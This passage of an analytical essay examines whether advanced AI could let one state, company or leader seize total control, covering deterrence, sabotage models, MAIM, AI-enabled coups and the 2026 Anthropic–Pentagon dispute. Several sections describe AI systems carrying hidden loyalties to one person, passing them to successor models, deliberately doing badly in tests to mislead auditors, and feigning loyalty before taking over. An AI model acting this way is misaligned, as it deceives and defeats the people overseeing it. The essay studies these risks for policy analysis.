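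Fearon doubts that an AI lead would give much power over a nuclear-armed state, because that state could still respond to any threat to its vital interests by raising the risk of nuclear war. Winter-Levy adds that sanctions, cyberattacks and propaganda have a poor record of forcing nuclear-armed states to give way on things they care about.

Nuclear deterrence leaves a lot unprotected. Only nine states have nuclear weapons, and the rest depend on allies that might not risk their own cities for them. Even a nuclear power can't credibly threaten nuclear war over every loss. If the leader in AI took a nuclear rival's export markets, then its best scientists, then most of the resources in space, the rival might not consider any single step worth a war.

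Fearon also concedes that he has no answer if AI could brainwash or blackmail a country's leaders. He considers the idea of AI persuading a whole nation fanciful, and expects AI propaganda to increase distrust and division rather than produce obedience. But blackmailing a few dozen people is a much smaller task than persuading a nation, and a nuclear arsenal doesn't protect a state whose leaders are under someone else's influence.

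### Why a rival might act first

A state that expects to lose its deterrent has a reason to act before losing it. Pimpale warns that interference with the leader's AI works only if it comes early, before the leader has trained systems good enough to keep the lead. A small bargaining model shows why the leader can't easily persuade its rival not to act.

Suppose a leader and a rival are dividing something worth 100. They are equally strong, so each has 50. In a war the winner takes everything, and each side loses 20 by fighting. In a year the leader's AI will be ready, and the rival's chance of winning a war will drop from 50 per cent to 10 per cent.

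If the rival waits and then fights, it can expect 10 − 20 = −10. It would do better to give up everything without fighting, so the leader can take the whole 100. If the rival fights now, it can expect 50 − 20 = 30, so fighting now is better than waiting.

The leader can also expect only 30 from a war now, so both would gain from a deal that permanently gave the rival 40 and the leader 60. But a year later the leader could break the deal, and the rival would have to give in. The rival should accept only if it thinks the leader is at least 75 per cent likely to keep its word. Political scientists call this a commitment problem. It can arise even if neither side is aggressive, because a leader that means to keep the deal today may have a different government in a year.

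Nuclear weapons make open war much less attractive. If a war would reduce each side's payoff by 200, the rival's expected payoff from fighting now is −150, so it would rather wait, even if waiting leaves it with nothing. Sabotage then becomes the tempting choice. Suppose sabotage lowers the rival's payoff by 5 and, if it does not escalate into nuclear war, has a 60 per cent chance of stopping the leader and preserving the even split.

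| Rival's choice | What it can expect |
|---|---|
| Wait, and be dominated | 0 |
| Non-nuclear war now | 30 |
| Nuclear war now | −150 |
| Sabotage, no chance of escalation | 25 |
| Sabotage, 5 per cent chance of escalation | 16 |
| Sabotage, 20 per cent chance of escalation | −10 |

In this example sabotage is worth the risk as long as the chance of escalation is below about 14 per cent.

The calculation so far assumes the rival is certain that waiting means being dominated. If it has doubts, waiting looks better, because it may keep its 50. With a 5 per cent chance of escalation, sabotage makes sense only if the rival sees at least a 48 per cent chance that the leader's AI will bring dominance. What governments believe therefore matters as much as what AI can do. Karl Mueller of RAND makes the same point in his paper for Kreps and colleagues, arguing that a government that fears a disarming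 strike may act even if such a strike is impossible. In 2018, Defense One's *Experts Say AI Could Raise the Risks of Nuclear War* reported RAND's warning that even a modest improvement in tracking missiles could make states feel much less secure.

Chinese leaders don't seem to be near that point. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr reads most reports as showing that Chinese experts expect a gradual competition, in which applying AI matters as much as having the best model. Mueller suggests that China might prefer to let the Americans develop superintelligence first and then copy it, in which case sabotage would destroy the research China hoped to steal. There is also a precedent for restraint, since the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s but left it alone. However, China's first bombs could not have disarmed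 the United States, whereas some people expect superintelligence to let the United States disarm China.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Hendrycks and colleagues think the threat of sabotage could keep the peace. They call their proposal Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. It works like this:

1. A state starts a project that could give it superintelligence well before anyone else.
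2. Its rivals see a threat to their survival either way. If the state controls its AI, it could dominate them, and if it loses control, the AI could endanger everyone.
3. The rivals spy on the project to find out how far it has got.
4. If it looks dangerous, they sabotage it secretly, so that the AI turns out worse than planned.
5. If that isn't enough, they move on to open cyberattacks, then to physical attacks on data centres, and finally to threats against targets that have nothing to do with AI.
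6. Because every state expects this, none tries for a monopoly.

Hendrycks and colleagues say the great powers are already in this standoff, because AI projects are easy to spy on and damage. They want governments to acknowledge the standoff and make it safer, but they don't intend it to be permanent. It would give states a reason to accept inspections, so that they could eventually develop more capable AI without being attacked.

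*Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025) criticised the proposal soon after it appeared, and Mazarr has since expanded on the criticism. He doubts that any government could know enough about a rival's progress to justify starting a war. Hendrycks and colleagues answer that states can spy on most AI companies with little more than access to their phones or office chat, and that the threat of sabotage gives states leverage to demand inspections. AI systems could carry out the inspections and report only whether a project was following the rules. But even inspectors with access may not be able to tell how fast a project is advancing. After METR spent weeks inside Anthropic, estimates of how much AI progress had sped up still varied widely.

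Mazarr also sees no clear point at which to attack, because he expects superintelligence to arrive through many small steps, and sooner in some fields than in others. Under the proposal, states would spell out which responses they would use and in what order, and would distinguish dangerous projects from ordinary AI services. A rival would then know what happens after it crosses the line, but not where the line is. Fully automated AI research would be hard to use as the line, because companies are automating their research a few tasks at a time.

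Sarah Kreps argues that a long period of ambiguity before AGI is more dangerous than AGI itself, and that a faster, more open race might therefore be safer. Miles Brundage, writing in the same collection, thinks speed is dangerous too, because competitors cut corners on safety. If both are right, sabotage that slows AI down would give developers more time for safety but would also prolong the ambiguity.

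Developers could also disperse their computing power. Mazarr says that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and colleagues mainly address the option of burying data centres. They estimate that this would take three to five times as long as ordinary construction and cost hundreds of billions of dollars, and they argue that hackers and disloyal staff could still get in. These are good objections to building a single fortified site, but they are weaker against a state that spreads its work over many ordinary sites. Dispersal would probably protect least against secret sabotage, which can target the AI rather than the buildings.

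The most serious objection is that a crisis could get out of control. Mazarr and his RAND colleagues fear a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror", in which each side watches the other with near-paranoia. Hendrycks and colleagues answer that better cyberattacks would make missiles unnecessary, and that remote data centres would keep cities out of danger if missiles were used anyway. This might make each attack less risky, but sabotage usually only delays a project, so rivals would have to repeat it. If each attempt had a 5 per cent chance of leading to nuclear war, the chance over ten attempts would be about 40 per cent.

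Secrecy makes the threat of sabotage more believable, because a saboteur that expects to stay hidden has less to fear. But it also makes sabotage harder to deter, since, as Mueller notes, threats of retaliation do little against an attacker who expects not to be identified. Retaliation in kind may also fail to deter a state that is losing the AI race, because the leader loses more if both sides lose their best AI projects.

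*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends that the United States make its AI industry harder to disrupt and prepare defences against rivals' AI-enabled weapons. This is nearly the opposite of MAIM, which relies on keeping AI projects vulnerable. The advice makes sense if nuclear deterrence survives, because neither side then needs to stop the other's AI development. But if the leader could disarm its rivals, protecting its AI industry would remove their last chance to prevent that.

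### The Manhattan Trap

Those who want the United States to race for superintelligence usually argue that whoever builds it first will gain a decisive military advantage, and that other governments know this and will try to build it themselves. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) accept both assumptions for the sake of argument and conclude that racing would then be self-defeating.

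If superintelligence would let one state disarm the others, that state's rivals have good reason to attack its project before it is finished. Katzke and Futerman see only three ways to avoid such an attack. The rivals might not understand what is at stake, but then they aren't racing and there is no need to beat them. The project might stay secret, but it would need too many chips, too much electricity and too many people to hide. Or the rivals might expect to win, which means the race is so close that nobody has time to spare for safety. Good security would stop rivals from erasing the lead by stealing the research, but it would also give them more reason to attack.

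A state that avoids war must still control the superintelligence it has built. To overpower every army and every other AI system, a superintelligence would have to improve faster than anyone could react, which would also leave its developers the least time to learn to control it. Even if they succeeded, the few people in charge of it could overthrow their own government.

Katzke and Futerman therefore describe the race as a trust dilemma, in which each state prefers to hold back as long as the other does. They give each state a payoff of 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. (Their printed table appears to swap these last two figures, since it contradicts their description.) With these payoffs, a state does better by holding back if it thinks its rival is at least 11 per cent likely to do the same. Even very imperfect inspections could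 give it that much confidence.

They also explain why a cautious government might race anyway. Suppose the United States thinks it has a 10 per cent chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20 per cent chance that China will build it if the United States doesn't. If it considers Chinese dominance as bad as losing control, it will build superintelligence. But an agreement that cut the chance of China building superintelligence to below 10 per cent would reverse the decision.

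The argument depends heavily on the payoff of 2 for racing alone. If a state could expect 9 from racing alone, it should hold back only if it thought its rival was at least 50 per cent likely to hold back too. If it could expect more than 10, it should race whatever its rival did, and the trust dilemma would become a prisoner's dilemma. A government that trusted its engineers, expected its rivals to hesitate and didn't fear its own officials could easily convince itself that the payoff was above 10. Katzke and Futerman give good reasons to think this estimate would be wrong, but a government that believed it could still start a race.

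Katzke and Futerman may also be too optimistic about inspections. They rely on research by Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, which finds that arms control works best when a weapon is easy to distinguish from civilian technology and isn't integrated into the economy. Katzke and Futerman think a superintelligence project would meet both conditions. But Vaynman and Volpe, in their paper for Kreps and colleagues, put AI in a "dead zone" where monitoring would expose too many military and commercial secrets. Current practice supports Vaynman and Volpe, since OpenAI uses its computing power to serve customers as well as to do research.

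Another objection is that the military advantage might not decide the outcome of many wars. Most wars are limited, with each side committing only part of its strength to a particular aim. The United States failed in Afghanistan despite a huge technical lead and about $2.3 trillion in spending, and Winter-Levy adds the example of Vietnam. If superintelligence didn't settle such conflicts, a state would have less reason to race for it, and its rivals would have less reason to attack.

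This objection applies better to ordinary foreign policy than to total control. The United States gave up in Afghanistan because winning wasn't worth the lives, money and political support it would take. An army of robots could reduce those losses, and a leader that believed its survival was at stake would accept much greater ones. The objection is stronger, however, against a leader that wants to rule the whole world, because it would have to win many limited conflicts and then govern the losers.

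### How long a lead would have to last

Winter-Levy compares how fast a leader can turn AI progress into a military advantage with how fast its rivals can adapt. Deterrence fails if the leader finishes first, which depends partly on when the rivals notice.

Nuclear-armed rivals would notice a worldwide network of sensors or a huge missile defence long before it was complete. Suppose it takes five years to build, and a rival notices after one year and needs two more to hide its weapons better and add new ones. The rival would be ready two years before the system was finished. If it was only months behind in AI, it would also have AI as capable as the leader's was at the start for most of that time. For this approach to work, the lead would have to last for most of the construction period, which means several years unless AI makes construction much faster.

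A software breakthrough could make a much shorter lead dangerous. If a new model got far more out of the images and signals a state was already collecting, there would be nothing new for a satellite to photograph. Winter-Levy thinks other states might not know about the breakthrough. They would then have no reason to adapt, and a lead of a few months might be long enough to attack. The leader would still have to risk its own cities on a system that no one had tested in war. Lalwani doubts that a president would simply believe a report that an AI had located every Chinese nuclear weapon.

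A secret advantage is useless for making threats, because once the leader reveals it, the rival can start moving its weapons and adding decoys. So a lead of a few months could defeat deterrence only if it stayed hidden until the leader used it in a surprise nuclear attack. To make nuclear-armed rivals obey without a war, a leader would need an advantage that those rivals could see but couldn't undo for years.

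## Whether a company or a head of government could take control alone

Even if a country had enough AI to dominate its rivals, nobody could use its power without help from many other people. Anyone who wanted total control for themselves would first have to overcome that dependence. Davidson, Finnveden and rosehadshar (2025), in *AI-enabled coups*, suggest that such a person's best strategy might be to stage a coup in whichever country leads in AI, then extend their control to the rest of the world. (The last name is Rose Hadshar's username.) Their post introduces a longer paper, Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), which names the leaders of AI projects, heads of state and military officials as the people most likely to attempt a coup.

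### Why rulers have always needed other people

A ruler needs other people to carry out orders. In the 1740s the philosopher David Hume pointed out that the governed always have force on their side, because they far outnumber their rulers, and that rulers therefore depend on what people think of them. Even a tyrant who frightens everyone else needs guards who are willing to enforce his orders.

In a recent example from South Korea, President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law on the night of 3 December 2024 and sent troops to the National Assembly. Many of the soldiers were visibly reluctant, and staff barricaded the doors. About two and a half hours after the declaration, 190 lawmakers who had got inside voted unanimously to end martial law. The head of the special forces later testified that he hadn't carried out an order from Yoon to drag the lawmakers out.

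A coup can fail even when soldiers obey. In March 1920, troops took Berlin for the nationalist politician Wolfgang Kapp, and the elected government fled. Civil servants ignored his orders, the central bank refused to give him money, and a general strike shut down the city's transport and power. Kapp gave up after four days.

Coups are rare in mature democracies because soldiers there are loyal to democratic institutions and, Forethought adds, expect other soldiers to be loyal too. That expectation matters because officers who might join a coup that was sure to succeed have a strong reason to stay out of one they expect the rest of the army to crush.

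Needing many people also makes a plot hard to hide. Suppose each person has a 97 per cent chance of keeping quiet and following orders, independently of the others. The chance that everyone does so is 74 per cent in a plot that needs 10 people and 5 per cent in one that needs 100. A plot that needs only one person and many machines avoids this problem, provided the machines are reliable.

### How AI could remove the need for them

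AI systems and robots that could do everything soldiers, officials and workers do would remove all of these obstacles. Strikes would achieve nothing, and a new ruler could replace even the people who had helped in the coup. Robots are still a long way from this, though Forethought cites a rough estimate that a humanoid robot costs about $18 an hour to run and that mass production could cut that to below $1. A plotter wouldn't need the whole army to be automated, because a few battalions have been enough for past coups when they could stop the rest of the army from intervening.

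Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe three ways in which this could put power in very few hands.

**Open loyalty to one leader.** Human staff are loyal to many things, including the law, their colleagues and their consciences, but developers could train AI systems to obey a single person. Forethought gives the example of an army that buys robot soldiers during a crisis, when nobody has time to argue about details. The robots follow both the law and the head of state, and no one has settled which comes first if the two conflict. The right rule isn't obvious, because leaders have legitimate authority, and in a constitutional crisis the courts, the legislature and the president may disagree about what is legal.

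**Hidden loyalty.** An AI system could appear to serve an institution while working for someone else, as a spy does. Forethought thinks the head of an AI project is in the best position to arrange this, especially after AI has replaced the engineers who would otherwise notice. Each generation of AI would help build the next and could pass the loyalty on, eventually to the systems that armies buy. In experiments, researchers have already trained models to hide their aims, but so far the deception is basic and easy to detect.

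One group might have exclusive access to AI that is far better than any other at planning, hacking and weapons design. This could happen because one project pulls ahead of the others or because fewer people within a project have access. Many employees can use their company's best models today. If AI took over the research, employees would no longer need that access, and executives could cite security as a reason to keep the most dangerous abilities to themselves.

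Exclusive access to advanced AI makes both hidden and open loyalties in AI systems more dangerous. Auditors need good AI to find a hidden loyalty in a very capable system, and if only one project has good AI, they have to borrow it from the people they are auditing. While several companies are within months of one another, a government can use one company's models to examine another's. The danger of hidden loyalties therefore depends largely on how far ahead the leader is, as does the question of whether one country could gain total control over others. The danger of open loyalty depends much less on the size of the lead, because a president could fill an army with obedient robots of ordinary quality, as long as no one else in the country had any.

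Someone could attempt a coup even if alignment had failed, using AI systems that only pretended to be loyal, and might rule until those systems took over.

### How a company might do it

In June 2026 Ajeya Cotra argued on Planned Obsolescence that a government might come to depend on the company it was supposed to restrain. AI already finds flaws in software faster than people can repair them, so developers need AI to make the repairs. Cotra expects people to need AI to defend against fraud, propaganda and eventually armed drones as well. If an intelligence explosion then put one company far ahead, no other company's AI would be good enough to defend against it, and people would have to rely on that company's own AI for protection, such as Claude if the company were Anthropic.

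If the police and the army relied on one company's AI, and that AI obeyed the company's chief executive, the government would in effect be staffed by double agents. The company could also keep its best AI to itself and use it to develop weapons that threatened the army from outside.

Timing is a problem for both a company and a head of government. A company with a lead of a few months would probably face an army that still used older systems from several suppliers, and it would struggle to hide the factories needed to make private weapons. Like a country with a short lead, it would have its best chance in software, where updates take hours and dependence on its systems could develop much faster.

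The usual reply is that a government would notice a company preparing to take control and could stop it. Even a very rich company has no soldiers. The police could arrest its executives and engineers and seize its data centres, and a government could order the cloud companies that rent chips to OpenAI and Anthropic to switch those chips off. Linch, commenting on Cotra's post, thought full or partial nationalisation much more likely than a company overpowering the state.

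Whether a government would stop a company from taking control depends partly on what the government knows. Companies already use models internally for months before releasing them to the public, and Forethought worries that an AI with a hidden loyalty could deliberately do badly in tests, so that outsiders would underestimate it. A government might also notice the threat but hesitate to act. If it believed that the company was its country's best hope of staying ahead of China, it might fear that crippling the company would give up that lead, and the company's executives would surely make the same argument.

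Seizing the company wouldn't break up its power either. The AI would still exist, and the head of government would now control it.

### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

In 2026 the AI company Anthropic and the American government had a serious dispute over who decides what an AI may be used for. Anthropic had relaxed its terms for national security customers, but its contracts still ruled out putting its AI, Claude, in charge of autonomous weapons or using it for mass spying on Americans. In January the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, ordered his department to put "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to accept that wording. Anthropic refused two days later. These dates come from the later court opinion, as summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

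On 3 March the department declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk", and three days later it ordered its staff to remove the company's products within 180 days. It used two procurement laws, according to the law firm A&O Shearman's *DoW and Anthropic showdown continues*, so Anthropic had to challenge the department in two courts. President Trump also banned the company from the whole government, and Hegseth told military contractors to stop doing any business with it.

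The courts have disagreed. Rita Lin, a judge in San Francisco, temporarily blocked one designation in March, while an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend the other, as Metz reported in *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk*. In August Lin found that the administration had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its views on AI safety. She struck down the designation in her case and blocked both the government-wide ban and the order to contractors. In September the Washington court upheld the other designation 2–1, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

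In October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026) and warned that other American firms could face punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expected in late November that the full court would agree, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

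Neither side has won outright. The government removed Anthropic from military systems, and the company says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in lost business. But Anthropic kept its restrictions and was still earning more than OpenAI in October. Hegseth could refuse to buy Claude, but he couldn't make Anthropic sell it on his terms, at least by these means.

The dispute is an encouraging but rather easy test of whether a government could stop a company from taking over. Anthropic wasn't trying to take over anything, and it responded by going to court. The Pentagon also judged that it could do without Claude within six months, so the dependence that Cotra fears did not yet exist. In a real attempt at control, the government would presumably do more than cancel contracts, but it might have less time. About two months passed between Hegseth's order and the designation, and the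 litigation was still going on nine months after that.

The dispute is more informative about heads of government. Autonomous weapons and mass surveillance would let a ruler manage with fewer soldiers and police officers, and here a private company was refusing to supply them. The judges who sided with the Pentagon worried that an overly constrained AI might shut down in the middle of a military operation, which is a reasonable concern for an army. But an AI must be able to refuse orders if it is to refuse to help with an illegal coup, so an army that buys only AI that never refuses has given up this protection.

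### Why checks on a head of government may fail from inside

A company that wants to seize power has to defeat the government, while a head of government already has legal command of the army, the power to appoint senior officials and, in many countries, emergency powers. The courts and the legislature can object, but they have no troops, so they rely on officials to obey the law even when the head of government wants them to break it.

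These officials limit a leader by leaking, resigning, asking for orders in writing, or delaying. If AI systems did their work, most of these limits would disappear, even if the constitution stayed the same. Forethought imagines a popular president who fills the executive branch with AI that puts presidential directives first and checks only lightly whether they are legal. The press protests and officials resign, but more AI takes over their jobs. Judges allow it under pressure from the president.

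Each of these steps has an innocent explanation. AI is cheaper than civil servants, the military is supposed to obey the commander-in-chief, and secrecy protects the country from foreign spies. A leader who wasn't planning a coup might want all of them, and if anyone later decided to attempt one, the means would already be in place. In South Korea, by contrast, Yoon had to find out during the night whether the army would follow him. If robots that always obeyed the president had been guarding the Assembly, the 190 lawmakers would probably not have reached the chamber.

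A head of government still needs very good AI, which in the United States comes from private companies. If a company refuses, as Anthropic did over surveillance and weapons, the leader has to get the AI elsewhere or take the company over. If it agrees, both lose their main restraint, because the company no longer has to fear the government and the leader no longer has to fear that the company will refuse.

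Courts and parliaments could use their own AI systems to read every contract and check every order much faster than their staff can now. But a parliament that discovers a coup in time still needs someone with weapons to stop it, and whether it can find anyone depends on whose orders the army's AI follows.

### What AI has done for autocrats so far

Research on dictatorship gives some reasons to doubt that AI will free a ruler from depending on other people. In *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* (2012), Milan Svolik counted 303 authoritarian leaders who lost power by unconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008. Regime insiders removed about two-thirds of them in coups, while popular uprisings removed only about a tenth.

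A ruler could use AI to watch the generals, but would then depend on whoever runs the AI. A ruler who can't read the code has to trust an engineer or another AI system. Forethought responds that AI could replace the engineers too. The ruler would then depend entirely on machines that no one around them could check. This may be safer than depending on generals if alignment works, but a frightened dictator might doubt that it does.

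Frightened people also tell their ruler what he wants to hear. The economist Ronald Wintrobe called this the dictator's dilemma, because the more a ruler represses people, the less he can learn about what they really think. AI trained on what they say has the same problem. In *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control*, the political scientist Eddie Yang tested this with data on censorship in China and found that an AI censor was less accurate where there had already been more censorship and repression. It did worst during crises, when people suddenly said what they thought. More data of the same kind didn't easily fix the problem, though uncensored material from freer countries helped.

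In *Spirals of Delusion* (2022), Henry Farrell, Abraham Newman and Jeremy Wallace expect AI to repeat an autocrat's mistaken beliefs back to him in a form that looks like objective confirmation. He could then make disastrous mistakes, including starting wars he can't win.

A government can buy AI surveillance systems without becoming a dictatorship. In *The Global Expansion of AI Surveillance* (2019), Steven Feldstein found such systems in 51 per cent of advanced democracies and 37 per cent of closed autocracies. How governments use them depends on their institutions and on how much resistance they meet.

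However, *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) found that Chinese local governments bought more facial-recognition AI after unrest, and that the purchases reduced later protests. The AI only needed to recognise faces in a crowd to do this, without understanding anyone's private opinions.

These studies all concern tools that help officials do their jobs, so they provide fairly little evidence about AI that replaces officials. Wintrobe's dilemma hurts a ruler who needs the public's work and has to guess how far he can push people before they rebel. If robots did the work and the fighting, he could be quite wrong about public opinion and survive. His ignorance would be more dangerous in dealing with foreign rivals, who could still punish a mistake. The evidence is therefore a stronger reason to doubt that an autocrat could rule the world than to doubt that he could keep control of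 a single country.

### An attempt to put numbers on it

*Paths to extreme power concentration* (nonplus, 2026), a post from Forethought's newsletter, puts the chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling the future at about 23 per cent. The estimate assumes that superintelligence arrives this century and that AI systems reliably do what the people in charge of them intend.

Most of the 23 per cent involves a head of government. The two biggest contributors are an autocracy overtaking the democracies in AI and a democratic leader allying with a leading AI company. Company leaders account for only about 8 per cent, mainly because their own government would probably notice the danger and could step in.

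Someone who doubts the two assumptions should lower the figure. If there were a 60 per cent chance that both held, the cases where they hold would contribute about 14 per cent to the overall risk. The remaining 40 per cent includes cases where superintelligence arrives and nobody can control it, which would bring other dangers.

The estimates by nonplus combine gut feelings with a simple model whose inputs are more detailed gut feelings, and nonplus says the ranges are wide. Small changes to the inputs of such a model can change the result a lot. If a route to power has four steps, each with a 50 per cent chance of success, the whole route has about a 6 per cent chance. At 60 per cent a step the chance is 13 per cent, and at 40 per cent it is less than 3. Few people could say whether their gut feeling about each step towards a coup in the 2030s is closer to 40, 50 or 60 per cent. Nobody has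 seen an event of this kind either, so there is no record to check forecasters' judgement against.

The number also measures something slightly different from total control. Two dictators who divided the world between them, each with ten advisers, would count towards the 23 per cent, although neither could overrule the other. A democratic government that dominated every other country might have total control over the people outside its own, but it would not count because more than 25 people would have a say in what it did.

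The ranking may be more useful than the total. It rests on the judgement that governments can restrain companies better than anyone can restrain governments, which the events of 2026 give some support. But the ranking might change if a company could become dangerous before its government noticed. Someone who expected a very fast intelligence explosion, hidden inside one company, should assign company leaders a probability well above 8 per cent, though perhaps not above that of heads of government, who could still demand the results.

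### Losing control without a coup

Hadshar thinks power could also become extremely concentrated while everything looked normal. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, she describes an America in which elections still take place and the candidate who offers the nicest material benefits wins. Voters don't mind much, because they are getting rich. Meanwhile, a few oligarchs decide foreign policy, choose what to invest in, and shape what people read and believe. In the written summary of the interview, Qureshi contrasts these gradual changes with the deliberate power grabs, such as military coups, that most people worry about.

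A company or a head of government could take control alone because governments would need their citizens less. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that economies, states and cultures have served human interests only because they couldn't work without human participation. A state funded by taxes on AI profits would have much less reason to keep its people healthy, educated and reasonably content than one funded by taxes on wages. Companies that replaced their workers would also have more money to spend on politics, and could use it to defeat attempts to protect the remaining workers.

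Oil states are a partial precedent, since their governments can fund themselves without taxing many people. Michael Ross found in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001) that oil wealth goes with less democratic government. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed individual countries over a much longer period in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011) and concluded that oil had not generally made them more authoritarian. Norway was a solid democracy before it found oil and has stayed one. If AI is like oil, countries with strong institutions have a decent chance of keeping them. But even the richest oil state needs human soldiers and police, so the comparison probably understates how much AI could reduce a government's dependence on people.

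In Kulveit and colleagues' account, people could lose influence to a system of companies and governments that no one controls, as each organisation hands decisions to AI because its competitors do. Hadshar's version has identifiable winners, but a handful of oligarchs who quarrel with one another are not a single actor. They would have total control only if they settled their differences or one of them defeated the rest.

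Slow change gives voters, courts and foreign governments more time to respond than a coup does, but it is less likely to prompt a response because no single step looks like an emergency. Rules that prevent coups would do little here, since every decision in Hadshar's scenario could be legal. People who might object could still vote, but if AI did nearly all the work and the fighting, they could no longer back up their votes by refusing to cooperate.

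## Whether a balance among several powers would last

If no company, president or AI system takes control at first, and the world enters the age of advanced AI with several roughly equal powers, total control might be impossible for years or decades. But a balance that eventually collapses only postpones the problem, so it matters how long balances tend to last and what ends them.

### How often one state has come to dominate

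Many scholars of international relations expect balances to last. According to balance-of-power theory, states want to survive, so when one threatens to dominate, the others form alliances against it or build up their own strength. The theory comes mostly from the history of modern Europe, where coalitions defeated Napoleon and Hitler.

*Testing Balance of Power Theory in World History* (Wohlforth, Little and colleagues, 2007) examines how the theory fares elsewhere. A companion book, *The Balance of Power in World History* (Kaufman, Little and Wohlforth, 2007), collects the eight case studies, which range from the Assyrian Empire around 900 BCE to East Asia in 1900 and include the Greek city-states and Persia, the rise of Rome, ancient India, ancient China and the Americas. In case after case, one state came to dominate. That result alone would refute the theory, so Kaufman and colleagues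 also asked whether states had tried to balance and been overwhelmed.

Wohlforth and colleagues suggest several reasons why balancing against a rising power fails. Resisting it is a burden that each state would rather leave to its neighbours. Governments are often unsure which neighbour is the real danger, and the rising power can buy off some governments. Copying its reforms would also hurt powerful people at home. They conclude that domination is likely when the leading state can govern what it conquers, so that each conquest makes it stronger, and when no new great power arrives from outside.

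AI could make the first condition much easier to meet. Distance, corruption and a shortage of capable officials limited most empires, and AI administrators might have none of these problems. The second condition already holds in one sense, because there is no undiscovered continent from which a new great power could appear. But a new company could still rise within the existing system, as Anthropic did in five years, and so could a fast-growing country.

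This history is weaker evidence about total control than it first appears. The eight cases are not a random sample, and Kaufman and colleagues define hegemony as effective control over another state's foreign policy, far less than total control. Each system also covered only part of the world, and even Rome bordered the Parthian Empire.

History does refute the idea that a balance of power reliably restores itself. Nexon (2009), in *The Balance of Power in the Balance*, reviewed four books on the subject and found strong evidence against treating balance as the natural tendency of international politics. Duck of Minerva's *W(h)ither balance-of-power theory?* allows for a weaker version of the theory, in which states care a great deal about relative power but don't necessarily equalise it.

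### How Qin conquered its rivals

The Chinese states kept one another in check for three centuries before one of them, Qin, conquered the rest. Hui's *Toward a Dynamic Theory of International Politics* dates the start of this system to 656 BCE, when an alliance first formed against the southern state of Chu. Chu and four other states tried to dominate at various times but failed, because others combined against them or because they overreached.

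Qin was one of the weaker great powers until 356 BCE, when it began to copy its rivals' reforms and take them further. It replaced nobles with appointed officials, whose authority reached down to individual households. It gave land to peasants and taxed them heavily, conscripted its men, and rewarded soldiers for victories. Qin started 11 of the 161 wars that involved a great power between 656 and 357 BCE, but 51 of the 95 between 356 and 221 BCE, and it won 47 of those 51.

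Other states responded to Qin's wars with an alliance only eight times. They were busy fighting each other, and 27 of the 95 wars included attacks among Qin's six main rivals. For a long time it also wasn't obvious that Qin was the main threat, because the eastern state of Qi looked at least as dangerous. In 284 BCE an alliance crushed Qi, which left Qin clearly the strongest state.

Qin was good at breaking alliances. In 312 BCE it offered the king of Chu 600 *li* of territory (a *li* is about half a kilometre) to abandon his alliance with Qi. He abandoned it, but Qin gave him only 6 *li*. In 247 BCE an alliance commanded by a general from the state of Wei defeated Qin's army. Qin then bribed officials in Wei to spread a rumour that the general wanted the throne. Wei's king dismissed him, and the alliance broke up. Between 230 and 221 BCE, Qin conquered its six remaining rivals one at a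 time.

The failures of cooperation could easily recur with AI. Whoever leads in AI could offer smaller countries cheap access to its models in return for staying neutral, or promise a rival's ally a share of the chips. Governments today also face several possible threats at once. India or France might worry about the United States, China or an American company, and help the wrong one to stop another. Nuclear weapons are the biggest difference from ancient China, since the states Qin conquered had no way to destroy it as they were being defeated.

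A faster rise to dominance could be either easier or harder for rivals to stop. Qin's rise took 135 years, and its rivals still didn't unite in time. An AI leader might rise in two or three years, which would leave even less time for diplomacy but would be harder to overlook. Hui points out that Napoleon's reforms resembled Qin's but came so suddenly that they alarmed everyone, whereas Qin seemed for decades to be only catching up. If the comparison holds, a country that slowly extended its lead in AI might provoke less resistance than one that leapt ahead.

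Hui doesn't think Qin was bound to win. Other states might have stopped it as late as 247 BCE, and early modern Europe fought similar wars without coming under one ruler. European kings hired mercenaries, borrowed money and sold public offices, which left them too weak to absorb what they conquered. The Qin dynasty collapsed in 206 BCE, 15 years after the final conquest, but the officials and institutions it had created made it much easier for the next dynasty, the Han, to reunify the empire.

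### The American nuclear monopoly

The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from July 1945 until August 1949, when the Soviet Union tested its first bomb. In those four years, the United States did not conquer the Soviet Union or stop it from building the bomb.

The United States did offer to give up its nuclear monopoly. In June 1946 the financier Bernard Baruch presented an American plan to the United Nations. An international authority would own or manage all dangerous nuclear activities and inspect every country, and no great power could veto the punishment of a violator. The United States would hand over its bombs once the system was working. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first and refused to give up its veto.

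Each side had good reason to fear the other's timetable. The American timetable required the Soviet Union to admit inspectors and stop its own work on bombs while the United States still had them. The United States, under the Soviet timetable, would have given up its advantage before anyone could check what the Soviet Union was doing. A UN commission approved the American plan in December 1946 by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but it was never carried out.

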